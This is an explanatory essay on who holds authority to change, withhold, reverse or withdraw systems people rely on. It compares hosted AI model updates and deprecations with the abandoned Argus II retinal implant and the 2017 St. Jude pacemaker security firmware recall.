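# Who Controls Updates to AI Systems That People Depend On

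## Who can change a system after people depend on it

An electronic implant such as the Argus II, an artificial retina whose maker stopped supporting it, goes on working until a part breaks. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers can change overnight, and the people who talk to it every day may find out only because it answers differently. Either way, somebody other than the user usually decides whether the system gets repaired, altered or shut down. Update authority is the practical and legal power to change, withhold, reverse or withdraw a system that people already use. It breaks down into five powers, and different people can hold them:

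1. issuing a change, which means writing a new version and getting it onto the system;
2. refusing a change and staying on the version one has;
3. reversing a change after it has happened;
4. withdrawing the system so that nobody can use it;
5. keeping the system running without the provider, the company that makes or runs it and normally issues its updates.

Providers nearly always hold the powers to issue and withdraw versions of a system. Who holds the other powers varies. A user may be able to decline an update or pick an older version from a menu. A clinician or an employer may decide on the user's behalf. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, left its GPT-5.5 Instant model switched off for large business customers until an administrator enabled it. OpenAI also offers these customers some older models for a limited period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise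 and Edu Users*. A regulator or a court can demand or forbid a change.

Third parties sometimes end up with the power to keep a model available after its developer retires it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which compares how AI companies disclose changes to models already in service, includes an example. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's cloud business, which also hosts Anthropic's models, listed it until September 10, giving customers who used it through Amazon 143 more days.

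### How an update reaches a device

Firmware is the software stored in a device that controls its hardware. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) describes how new firmware gets onto connected devices in general, including industrial sensors. The firmware author, normally the manufacturer, writes the firmware and a manifest, a small file that states which devices the update fits and where it belongs in the sequence of versions. The author signs the manifest with a cryptographic key and gives both to the device operator, the party that manages the devices in the field. In this design, the operator starts the update because, for security reasons, the author cannot do so directly.

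The device then checks that someone with the right authority signed the manifest, that the firmware arrived intact, that it fits the device, and that it is newer than the version already running. Sometimes the user must also confirm the update for safety reasons. After installation, the device usually restarts into a bootloader, a small program that verifies the new firmware before starting it. If the firmware fails that test, the bootloader has to start another valid copy or fetch one. Some devices carry a recovery version that can only install an update.

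That last arrangement is fine for a thermostat, but an implant needs a more capable fallback mode because the patient's heart or brain can't go without support during a download. Implants also complicate consent. Moran expects small connected devices to update without involving their users, and expects updates on ordinary computers to follow users' preferences. An implant is technically much closer to the thermostat, but the person it is inside may have strong views about what runs on it.

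The signature requirement can also prevent a device's legal owner from changing its code. A patient may own an implant outright, but the implant accepts only firmware signed with a key that somebody else holds. The check on a version's age stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known security hole, but it can also stop an owner who preferred the old version.

### How an update reaches a hosted AI product

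The comparison with firmware is weakest for hosted models, which run on the provider's computers and which people use over a network. The provider updates a model by changing a file or a setting on its own machines, and the user's next message goes to the new version. Nothing is sent to the user to install, so the user has no signature to check and no old copy to restore. The provider both writes the update and runs the system.

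A provider can also replace more than one part of a system. The most basic part is the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, which a provider can swap while keeping the model's name. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat in service for nineteen months while making ten documented releases under it, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. OpenAI does something similar openly with the name chat-latest. Its *Changelog* carries a notice that the model behind the name "will be regularly updated" and recommends other models for production use.

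Besides the weights, the provider controls the system instructions, text that it places before every conversation and that users seldom see. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, limiting the model's final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

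Memory is whatever the product carries forward from earlier messages or conversations, and it can fail even when the model's weights stay the same. In March Anthropic tried to speed up Claude Code by clearing old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the reasoning was cleared on every turn instead. The assistant kept working with less and less record of why it had started, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic also lowered the default amount of reasoning that month. The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and the company could not at first reproduce the problems users reported. None of these changes altered the model's weights. Customers who used the same models through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests,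 were not affected.

Safety filters screen what goes into a model and what comes out. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a filter can block a reply, rewrite it or make the model try again, so a product can behave quite differently from the model inside it. For example, Microsoft by default runs OpenAI models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not apply.

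A company can also change a system through routing, the step that picks which model answers. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, one message at a time. Users noticed and objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). A year later, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers to slower reasoning models, but ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes" (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*).

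A change to any of these layers can alter what users experience, and outsiders can rarely tell which layer changed. Abraham and Bucknall's sample includes seven providers that run both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. One person scored the providers from public documents, so the result reflects what companies publish, not how carefully they manage changes internally. Users trying to work out what changed, however, have only that published information.

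### Staying on a version, and going back to one

Version pinning lets a user stay on one fixed version while newer ones come out. Software developers often have this option. They can put off updating for a while by requesting a dated version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets that version's last day at December 11, 2026. The company promises developers at least six months' notice for its generally available models, three months for specialized variants and as little as two weeks for previews, or less where safety or compliance requires it. ChatGPT subscribers tend to get less notice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave them 30 days for GPT-4.5, and GPT-4o, which the company had already withdrawn and restored once, left ChatGPT fifteen days after OpenAI (2026) announced the date.

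Customers also cannot check that a pinned name still refers to the same model. No provider that Abraham and Bucknall examined gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model in use today is the one described in its safety documents. The obstacle does not seem to be technical, since Replicate, which hosts other people's models, labels each version with a fingerprint computed from its contents and keeps old versions available.

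Rollback means returning a system to an earlier version after an update. With a hosted product, the provider does this. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Anthropic likewise reversed or repaired all three of the Claude Code changes. Users could undo one of them themselves by raising the reasoning setting, but most left it at the new default, and the ability to refuse a change is less useful when people have to find it in a menu.

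Cesarano and Monperrus write that a business that has built on somebody else's model can restore its own instructions and filters, but not the model it tuned them to. Dated versions let customers choose which version to use, so the paper's claim that no version selector exists is true only after those versions expire. Guaranteeing lasting access to the same model would require either a neutral archive that the provider cannot alter or a copy that the customer holds. Customers can keep a copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but they then have to supply the hardware and manage without the provider's fixes.

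A saved conversation records what a system wrote but not the weights, instructions, filters or routing rules behind it, so it cannot replace a copy of the system. When someone reopens an old chat, whichever model is now in service reads the log and writes the next reply in its own style. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old conversations and custom GPTs (chatbots that users had configured) moved to newer models by default after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

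### What it means to depend on a system

People depend on a system when losing or changing it would cause bodily, emotional or operational harm that is hard to avoid quickly. Many people use a system without depending on it in this sense.

Dependence is clearest when the device is inside a person's body. If an implant stops working or malfunctions, the patient may lose a sense or a treatment, and replacing the implant may require surgery, if a replacement exists.

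Emotional dependence is harder to measure. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classed as relevant to teenagers. One user reported a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. Another described a character as dead after an update changed its personality. Some users tried to preserve their companions by copying old conversations into a new account, but one wrote that the same character, rebuilt on another service, would not feel like the same companion. The posts show that some people had these reactions despite knowing the companion was artificial. They cannot show how common such reactions are, because the researchers searched specifically for posts about attachment and distress.

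Operational dependence is mostly found in organizations. For example, a business writes software that relies on a model replying in a certain format, and the software breaks when the format changes. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to a series of Claude models and found such failures between versions, including one model that answered in JavaScript when the task called for Python. They also saw one function pass every test on one day and fail a test the next, with the model's name unchanged. They suspect an unannounced change, although with so few runs, randomness could explain it. They recommend that customers write down what their application requires and test each new version against those requirements before adopting it. This is sensible if the customer can stay on the old version in the meantime. If the provider has already made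 the switch, testing can only show the customer what has broken.

How much a protection helps depends on how people rely on the system. Six months' notice may be enough for a company that has to retest its software. It lets someone attached to an AI companion prepare for the loss but not prevent it, and it does very little for a patient whose implant has no replacement.

### Why no one can simply have a veto

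If the people who depend on a system could block any change to it, they could stop the provider from fixing a dangerous fault. Moran's account of firmware starts from security holes, which stay open until somebody installs a repair. Similarly, a user who stays on an old version of a model keeps its faults as well as its strengths. But a provider that can change a system at will can harm the people who rely on it through carelessness, cost-cutting, or well-meant changes.

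A change meant to fix a system often also harms some of the people who depend on it. OpenAI built its safety router to treat distressed people with more care, but some users whose conversations it moved felt the company was tampering with something they valued. Even a plain bug fix can create work for customers. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected a fault that had made two of its GPT-6 models worse at reading images, and it advised customers who relied on images to rerun their evaluations.

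So a rule that providers must never change a system would be a bad one, and so would a rule that they always may. A good deal turns on the particulars of each case, and five questions bring most of them out:

- Who could change the system?
- Who could refuse the change?
- What notice did people get?
- Could anyone undo it?
- Who paid when the provider left? Payment can mean money, but it can also mean a second operation, or months spent rebuilding software around a different model.

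## Implants whose makers stopped supporting them

More than 350 blind people had received the Argus II artificial retina by the time its maker, Second Sight Medical Products of Los Angeles, ran out of money in March 2020. The company did not switch off the implants, which kept working, some of them for years. But patients who phoned the company got no answer, and people with broken equipment had to find their own spare parts. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported this in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* after interviewing half a dozen patients, a cofounder of the company and eight doctors or researchers. StatNano (2022) reprinted their investigation in full.

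### What is in the eye and what hangs from the belt

An Argus II user wears dark glasses with a small video camera over the bridge of the nose. The camera sends its picture through a wire to a video processing unit (VPU), a battery-powered computer usually worn on the belt. The VPU reduces the picture to a pattern of 60 dots and sends it back to the glasses, which transmit the pattern and power wirelessly to an antenna on the outside of the eyeball. A cable runs from the antenna through the wall of the eye to 60 electrodes on the retina. The electrodes stimulate cells that the disease has spared, and the optic nerve carries the signal to the brain.

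Users see patches of light and shades of gray, which they must learn to interpret. How much this helped varied a lot. Terry Byland, the only person with one of the company's implants in each eye, explained on the radio alongside Strickland and Harris (2022), in *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark*, that he could see the white stripes of a crosswalk and stay between them. Linda Kirk found her implant more distracting than useful and stopped using it after a couple of years. Some other people had theirs removed. So at most 350 people depended on the device, and probably fewer.

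Anyone with a spare can replace the glasses or the VPU, but nobody can repair the part inside the eye. According to AccessGUDID's *Argus ll Clinician Programming System*, an entry in a US government device database, a clinician programs the electrical stimulation from a laptop with dedicated software, which connects to the VPU. The patient had the hardware and the clinic had the tool for adjusting it, while Second Sight had the designs, the spare parts and most of the people who understood how the system worked. Their knowledge did not become public when they left. A former engineer would speak to *Spectrum* only anonymously, because of a nondisclosure agreement.

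### The promise of support, and the collapse

European regulators approved the Argus II in March 2011, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in February 2013 under an exemption for devices that treat rare conditions. Second Sight charged about $150,000 for the device in the United States and still lost money. In an account published by Foundation Fighting Blindness (2022), the company said it had put more than $300 million into artificial vision over 24 years, while the Argus II had brought in under $32 million over seven years. In May 2019, Second Sight decided to stop making and implanting the device and turned to Orion, an implant that bypasses the eye and stimulates the brain.

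Patients learned of this in a letter dated July 18, 2019, in which the company assured them that it would keep "a full team of Customer Care and Vision Rehab Specialists" and had secured the supplies their devices would need. But the anonymous engineer told *Spectrum* that the company hardly supported the Argus after that.

Eight months later Second Sight (2020) announced that it would lay off about 84 of its 108 employees and wind down, because the pandemic had left it with little chance of raising money. The announcement went to investors on a business newswire, but nobody wrote to the patients. Byland found out secondhand. Ross Doerr, who had received his implant in 2019, heard rumors and called his vision therapist, who told him that she and her colleagues had just lost their jobs. Doerr later said he had learned that "lifetime support" meant support for the life of the company.

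The philosopher Anders Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge, argues that insisting on a moral duty to support implants is useless, since a firm that has gone bankrupt cannot carry it out. That is right about a firm that no longer exists, but Second Sight came close to bankruptcy and then recovered. In June 2021 it raised $57.5 million by selling shares, and it promised to concentrate on Orion. It also still had a limited stock of VPUs and glasses. As far as Strickland knows, most users were unaware of this until she and Harris started asking questions, after which the company wrote to them. It could easily have afforded to send that letter a year earlier. Byland is more forgiving. He had worked with the company's engineers since 2005 and thought they did their best until the funding ran out.

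### When something breaks

The *Spectrum* investigation opens with Barbara Campbell, who was changing trains in the New York subway when she heard a few beeps and her artificial vision went dark. Her implant failed in 2013, six years before Second Sight gave up on the product, so the end of support did not cause her loss. The company was thriving and fully staffed when it tried to repair the system, part of which was inside her eye, but the repair failed.

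Losing the maker's support mattered when a user's external equipment broke. Jeroen Perk, a Dutch customs investigator, used his Argus II for up to nine hours a day. In November 2020 the VPU fell from his belt and shattered. After a week of considering his options, including having the implant removed, he decided that he had to have his vision back and asked other Argus II users in Europe for parts. A patient who had stopped using the device and a doctor with a spare VPU replied. By February 2021 Perk had a refurbished system and could see as he had before the VPU broke.

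His repair is the most encouraging part of this case, though it depended on luck. He needed only a second copy of a box the company had already made, not its permission or any new code. But every such repair uses up a box, and the company had stopped making them. Its own replacement scheme had the same limit. According to Foundation Fighting Blindness, users could report damaged equipment to the center that had done their surgery, and the company would decide case by case whether to replace it.

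Some clinicians tried to go beyond repairs. Gislin Dagnelie of Johns Hopkins University set up a network of colleagues who still worked with Argus II patients, and they experimented with a thermal camera for finding faces, a stereo camera for filtering out the background, and software that recognizes objects. All of these work on the external half of the system, which people other than the maker can access. Strickland and Harris thought the experiments were unlikely to lead to commercial hardware soon.

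### The upgrades that never came

Second Sight had told patients to expect much better vision from the implants they already had. During tests in 2016 and 2017, Byland heard about "virtual electrodes," a software technique that would raise his 60 pixels to around 250, and about a new VPU. Other patients heard about thermal imaging and face recognition. Doerr learned in early 2020 that he was eligible for software upgrades, but within months his therapist told him he would not get them.

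A patient who misses out on an upgrade is harmed less than one who loses their sight, because they end up no worse off than before. But people had agreed to eye surgery for crude vision after hearing that it was only a beginning, and some might have chosen differently if they hadn't heard this. Doerr told Upworthy Science that his insurer paid nearly $500,000 for his implant and training, and he wondered how insurers would view the next such device.

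The law allowed some improvements. In November 2019 Second Sight asked for permission to modify the external components of the Argus II, and the FDA (2021) granted it eleven months after the layoffs. By then the company could legally make the changes but had lost most of the staff who could have done the work, and nobody else had both the designs and the permission.

### The medical cost of an unsupported implant

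In early 2020 Doerr began to suffer severe vertigo, and his doctor ordered an MRI scan to rule out a brain stem tumor. An MRI machine's magnetic field can interact with the implant, but the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit* for the Argus II allows scans in machines of 1.5 or 3.0 tesla, a measure of magnetic strength, if staff follow a set of instructions and leave the glasses and VPU outside the room. Scanner operators also had instructions to contact Second Sight first, however, and the company was not answering the phone. Doerr had a CT scan instead, which found nothing, and he told *Spectrum* that he still did not know whether he had a tumor. His dentist was afraid even to take an X-ray.

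It seems absurd that a patient's brain scan depended on a phone call to the implant's maker. Written instructions can remain usable after a company closes, but not if they tell the reader to call the company. Harris pointed out that Doerr's eye doctor could advise the hospital, but eye doctors are not experts on the implant.

Some of the harm that people associate with the Argus II has little to do with abandonment. In a study that the FDA required, 30 patients had 36 serious and 152 nonserious adverse events between 2007 and 2019, and the company was functioning for most of that time. *Spectrum* also reviewed all 90 reports on the device in an FDA database of adverse events, and nearly 80% of them described a surgical intervention. The database is a poor guide to how common problems were, because it collects unverified reports of serious problems. In a larger group of 244 patients, 83% had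 no serious event in the first two years. The hardware was also fairly durable. EyeNet Magazine (2016) reported that 24 of 30 trial participants had a working implant after five years. In 2020, patients lost help with problems that the device could always have caused.

Removing an implant also carries risks. Campbell discussed it with her doctors, decided another operation was not worth the risk, and kept the dead device in her left eye. Implant Register's *The human cost of neurotechnology failure* (2022) reports that when implant makers fail, their devices typically stay in place because surgery is too expensive or risky, or because doctors consider it unnecessary.

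### Who owns the Argus II now

In August 2022 Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, which was developing a drug-releasing implant, to form Vivani Medical. Just after the two companies announced the plan, Nano Precision's chief executive, Adam Mendelsohn, said he did not yet know what contractual obligations the merged company would have to Argus patients, who had Second Sight's implants in their eyes. He hoped to do right by them, but he wrote to *Spectrum* that the past was "simply not relevant to the new future."

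Vivani put the vision technology into a subsidiary called Cortigent, which by August 2023 had 14 staff and no factory. In a follow-up article that StatNano (2023) reprinted, *Spectrum* expected Argus II users to get a steady but dwindling supply of replacement parts and no upgrades. Cortigent tried to sell shares to the public and Vivani then tried to spin it off, but both attempts failed.

In July 2026 Cortigent agreed to merge with ClearOne, a former maker of conferencing equipment that sold that business but kept its stock market listing. On September 4 the deal was still pending and Cortigent was down to five full-time employees and four consultants, according to ClearOne's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). ClearOne hopes to raise between $10 million and $15 million, which it plans to spend on repaying a loan, Orion and a related device for stroke patients,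 manufacturing new devices, and general costs. The filing does not list support for the Argus II separately, although it cites patients' ten years and more of use as proof that the company's products are reliable. Koff (2026), in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home*, doubts that the money will cover even the large trial that Orion needs.

The technology has survived its maker's collapse, and investors may still benefit from it. Patients with the implant have gained much less, because each new owner wanted the patents and know-how for a different product and could get them without taking much interest in the old one.

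Orion's volunteers faced a similar decision about an implant on the surface of the brain. Six people received one. Benjamin Spencer, one of the six, told *Spectrum* that when Second Sight collapsed, they all considered having the implant removed while there was still money for the operation. One did so to have an MRI scan safely. ClearOne's filing attributes one early removal, apparently the same one, to "an unrelated medical condition," which is accurate but omits that the implant had to come out for the scan. By the end of the study in March 2025, surgeons had removed four of the six implants.

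### Other implants, other makers

Second Sight is the best-documented case, but it was not the first, and some patients have fared worse. George Kouvas and colleagues, bioethicists at the University of Basel, call the problem "neuroabandonment" and argue that an implant in the nervous system becomes part of a person's identity much more than other therapies do.

Autonomic Technologies, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, made a stimulator that sits in the cheek and interrupts cluster headaches, which are among the most painful headaches. The company collapsed in 2019. Drew (2022), in *Abandoned*, a feature for the journal *Nature*, profiled a man whose implant was still regularly sparing him attacks three years later. But according to Techdirt's summary of the case, *Patients Are Being Left High And Dry When Medical Implant Makers Implode*, he and other owners had lost access to the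 company's software. A stimulator that nobody can adjust may keep working for a long time, or it may slowly stop suiting the patient. The trade newsletter Neurotech Reports counted the company's collapse among the failures that had nothing to do with whether the treatment worked. Patients can't easily guard against such failures, because the clinical evidence for a treatment doesn't show whether its maker is financially sound.

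Nuvectra, of Plano, Texas, made the Algovita, a spinal cord stimulator for chronic pain, and filed for bankruptcy in 2019. The device's software, parts and expertise were then all held by a company under court protection from its creditors. In one way that is better than the company vanishing, because somebody can still buy the designs. Neurotech Reports thought at the time that a larger device maker might take over the Algovita, or that Nuvectra might survive. But whether a sale helps existing patients depends on what the buyer wants, and the history of the Argus II gives little reason for optimism when the buyer is interested in the next product.

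Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, took part in a trial of a brain implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. Its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant although it still worked and she wanted to keep it. NeuroVista had held the software and the expertise, so nobody could maintain the implant after the company dissolved.

The ethicist Marcello Ienca has likened removing Leggett's implant to forcibly taking an organ. Critics reply that this was a trial, that every participant had agreed in advance to removal, and that the alternative was unsupported hardware in the brain. The critics seem right that somebody had to plan for the end of the trial. But Leggett consented before she knew what living with the warnings would be like, so her consent is weak evidence of what she would choose afterwards. The Orion volunteers, by contrast, could decide for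 themselves whether to keep their implants, and two of the six still had them when the study ended.

People with these implants can become afraid well before anything breaks. Jen, whose implant came from NeuroControl, told the podcast Unexplainable that hearing of the company's closure was like facing her spinal cord injury for the first time again.

### How far this carries over to AI

An implant can outlast its maker, and a patient may notice no difference for a while. Perk lost his vision eight months after the layoffs, and only because he dropped part of the device. A hosted model, by contrast, stops working for everyone when the provider stops paying for the machines, and other users have no spare to offer. The closest AI counterpart to an Argus II is an open-weight model running on a person's own computer.

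Physically, the comparison between implants and chatbots fails almost completely. People can grieve for a lost AI companion, but they can stop using a chatbot without surgery or the risk of a detached retina. No defunct device stays in their body, and hospitals don't have to call the provider before a brain scan.

AI users could be better off than Perk in one respect. Every remaining Argus II user faces a shortage of parts such as VPUs, but copying a model's weights uses up nothing, so a provider that wanted to leave its users a working system could give each of them a copy. Some would lack the hardware to run it, but the software itself would be scarce only if someone chose not to share it.

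The patients' complaint was also nearly the opposite of the one AI users tend to make. Byland and Doerr wanted their systems to change but were left permanently with the last version, whereas the people who objected to ChatGPT's safety router didn't want the company to change theirs.

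## The pacemakers that needed a security update

Argus II patients wanted updates, but nobody was left to write them. In August 2017, by contrast, about 465,000 Americans with St. Jude Medical pacemakers were offered a firmware update. The manufacturer had written it to fix a security flaw, and the FDA had approved it. Patients and their doctors had to decide whether to install it, and most kept the old firmware.

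A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly or stops beating. These models could also communicate by radio with the computer a clinic uses to program them, and with Merlin@home, a transmitter in the patient's home that passes data to the doctor. In *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices*, Saxon cites studies in which remote monitoring reduced hospital stays and deaths. Saxon, a professor of medicine, also chairs the board that advises the pacemakers' manufacturer on cybersecurity, which may have influenced Saxon's account of how well the updates went.

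### A security warning from people betting against the company

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report claiming that attackers could crash St. Jude's heart implants or rapidly drain their batteries. The research came from MedSec, a security company. Muddy Waters was selling St. Jude's shares short, so it would profit if the price fell.

St. Jude denied the claims and sued for defamation in a Minnesota federal court, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. Researchers at the University of Michigan then examined the report and found that MedSec's demonstration had not crashed the implant, according to SecurityWeek's *St. Jude Medical Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers Over Security Vulnerabilities*. Muddy Waters and MedSec hired a consulting firm, Bishop Fox, which backed their findings.

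The accusers were right about the main point, though there was good reason to be skeptical in the autumn of 2016, since they stood to make money and independent academics had found a flaw in their evidence. In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that the devices were vulnerable (Fornell, 2017, *FDA Confirms Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of St. Jude’s Implantable Cardiac Devices, Merlin Transmitter*). Abbott Laboratories, which completed its purchase of St. Jude that month, settled with Muddy Waters shortly before releasing another round of patches in April 2018, according to Citeline's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*.

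An attacker near the patient could send commands to the pacemaker, change its settings or run down its battery, according to *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. In effect, the flaw gave the attacker some of the control that was supposed to belong to the patient's doctor. An attack would take a lot of skill, and neither the FDA nor Abbott knew of anyone who had carried one out on a patient.

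Abbott patched the home transmitter first, in January 2017, so that nobody could use it to send unauthorized commands to an implant. The company delivered the patch over the network, and patients did not have to visit a clinic or make a decision. According to Saxon, the patch reached about 300,000 transmitters, more than 80% of those belonging to actively monitored patients, within two months and without any adverse events. It probably also removed much of the danger, because an attacker now had to get close to the patient.

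### How clinics installed the update

The pacemakers themselves took longer to fix. The FDA approved new firmware for them on August 23, 2017, a year after the Muddy Waters report, and Abbott released it six days later. The update was officially a recall, though nobody had to return a device. In *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*, Mulero (2018) calls it the first recall the FDA had overseen because of a cybersecurity risk. The FDA and Abbott advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution, which would have meant operating on people whose devices were working.

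The FDA's notice, which CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces, describes the procedure. The patient has to come in because the firmware cannot be installed from home. Staff first print or save the pacemaker's settings in case the update erases them. A doctor or technician then holds a wand over the patient's chest, and the new firmware loads in about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker runs in backup mode, pacing the heart at a fixed 67 beats per minute whatever the patient's usual settings. It should then return to those settings, and staff check that it has. After the update, any equipment that tries to communicate with the pacemaker must first provide authorization.

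Several parties therefore shared authority over the update. Abbott wrote the firmware and the FDA approved it, but neither could install it in a patient's pacemaker. Suzanne Schwartz, an FDA official, called the risk from the flaw "unacceptable" in an interview for *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, an October 2017 Wall Street Journal story carried by Fox Business, but said the agency was in no position to make patients take the update. Congress had not yet given device makers specific cybersecurity duties, and requiring a maker to offer a fix would not require patients to accept it. In Australia and New Zealand, where 20,000 to 30,000 people had the devices, CSANZ's *Software upgrade info* (2017) told doctors that the programming computer would show an alert when they checked a pacemaker, but that the update would not install automatically.

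Doctor and patient were supposed to decide together at the next regular visit, after discussing how much the patient relied on the pacemaker, how old it was and what the patient preferred. In practice, doctors had most of the influence. Neither the cardiology department at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell nor Hartford Hospital recommended the update. John Mandrola, a heart rhythm specialist in Louisville, told the Journal that he would discuss it only with patients who asked. One patient called and accepted his advice against it. Mandrola may have been right about the medicine, but when patients never hear about an update, someone else has refused it for them.

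An experiment suggests that patients would often follow their doctor anyway. In *Beyond Clinical Risk*, Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026) asked 2,666 people in an online survey to imagine needing a pacemaker and to choose between one that could connect to the internet, which meant better care but a greater risk of hacking, and one that could not. People's existing trust in their physicians strongly influenced their choice, as did describing an attack as a threat to their physical safety. It made no detectable difference whether the risk information came from a clinician, the manufacturer or the FDA.

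The researchers then told participants that someone had found a flaw in the connected model and asked how likely they would be to switch off its connection. Most kept their original preference. More detailed warnings made people more confident in the device's security rather than scaring them, which counts against Mandrola's approach of saying nothing. However, the pacemakers were imaginary, and the study asked about disconnecting one, which is easier to picture than a firmware update.

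### The expected harm from updating everyone

The FDA's notice listed the rate of each type of failure in St. Jude's previous firmware updates. Multiplying each rate by 465,000, the number of affected Americans, gives the expected number of failures if all of them had taken the update. The rate for total loss of function was 0.003%, which comes to about 14 people.

| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected among 465,000 patients |
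|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, so the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of the patient's programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

Most of these failures would be fairly mild. The 749 patients would have the same flawed pacemaker as before, and the 107 would lose their settings, which a clinic could reenter if it had printed them. The other 14 would have a pacemaker that no longer worked. Many people's hearts can manage for a while without pacing, but for a pacing-dependent patient, whose heart may not beat adequately unaided, this would be an emergency. The FDA advised doctors to consider updating these patients' pacemakers only where temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker were available.

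There were no known attacks on the pacemakers. Steven Zweibel of Hartford Hospital put a patient's chance of being hacked at "one-in-a-billion," but he was using a figure of speech, and nobody had measured the real chance. Taken literally, his figure would mean about 0.0005 attacks among 465,000 people, and the update would be about 30,000 times more likely to disable a pacemaker than a hacker would be to attack it.

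Suppose an attack would be as bad as a total failure and the update would prevent every attack. The update is then worth installing if more than about one patient in 33,000 would otherwise be attacked during the remaining life of the pacemaker. If attacks struck at random and always came to light, finding none among 465,000 people would suggest a rate below roughly one in 155,000 so far, which favors not installing the update.

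But neither assumption is safe. Attackers choose when to start and whom to target, so a year without known attacks is weak evidence about the next one. Attacks might also go unnoticed. The cryptographer Matthew Green warned that malicious commands could leave no trace, according to Sophos' *Half a million pacemakers need a security patch* (2018). FDA officials made a similar point in *Striking the right balance when addressing cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (Maisel, Paulsen and colleagues), writing that doctors cannot quantify cybersecurity risks the way they quantify clinical ones.

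Still, a pacing-dependent patient could reasonably refuse. They would be taking a small, known, immediate risk to protect against something that, as far as the FDA knew, had never happened to anyone. Waiting would also let them see how other people's updates went. A patient due for a replacement soon had even less reason to accept, since pacemakers made from August 28 onward came with the new firmware.

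Other patients could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. Dick Cheney's doctors turned off the wireless features of his heart implant in 2007, when he was vice president and a much more likely target than most people. John Lando, a retired communications worker in New York, didn't think anyone would target him, but he would "rather be safe than sorry," so he got the update. It took minutes and went fine.

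### What happened to the patients who accepted

By October 2017 the FDA had received at least 12 reports of pacemakers malfunctioning during the update, none describing serious harm. Abbott would not say how many people had received the update, so nobody outside the company could calculate the rate of reported malfunctions.

Better data came out the following April. According to Sophos, about 0.62% of updates were incomplete and left the pacemaker in backup mode, nearly four times the rate the FDA's notice had led doctors to expect. Abbott's technical staff helped resolve every case by completing the update or restoring the old firmware. Another 0.14% of patients felt discomfort, such as stimulation of the diaphragm, while the device was in backup mode. At these rates, updating all 465,000 patients' pacemakers would mean about 2,900 incomplete updates and 650 people in discomfort.

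Saxon reports that no pacemaker permanently stopped working, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If one update in 33,000 caused such a failure, 10,000 updates would most likely pass without one. It would take about 100,000 updates without a failure to be reasonably confident that the true rate was lower than one in 33,000. Saxon doesn't say how many pacemakers were updated, only that about 25% of patients who had since visited a clinic had received the new firmware. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study with the same uptake and no pacing failures, but it doesn't give the number of patients either. Even a quarter of all 465,000 pacemakers would be only about 116,000.

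Uptake does not seem to have improved much. Doctors writing in January 2022 reported that 24% of eligible Abbott devices had been updated, compared with nearly 100% of actively used home transmitters. Patients hardly ever had to make a choice about the transmitter, whereas the pacemaker update required someone to raise the subject, the patient to agree, and the clinic to find time. The low figure therefore includes informed refusals as well as many cases where nobody raised the subject or followed it up, and the studies do not separate them.

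### The defibrillators, and a cost of refusing

In April 2018 Abbott extended the update to implantable defibrillators, which can stop a dangerously fast heart rhythm with an electric shock. About 350,000 patients had affected devices. The procedure was the same, except that the defibrillator might be unable to deliver a shock during the roughly three minutes it was in backup mode.

For the pacemakers, the FDA had asked doctors to decide whether the update suited each patient. This time it recommended the firmware for all eligible patients, although the timing could still depend on patient and physician preference, the American Hospital Association reported. One likely reason for the firmer recommendation is that the update also warned of battery failure, a risk cardiologists know how to weigh. Lithium clusters could suddenly drain the battery in some of these defibrillators, possibly leaving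 a patient without a lifesaving shock, and the new firmware made the device vibrate as a warning. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* reports that doctors could turn off the radio in defibrillators that could not accept the firmware, which blocked the attack but also gave up the benefits of remote monitoring.

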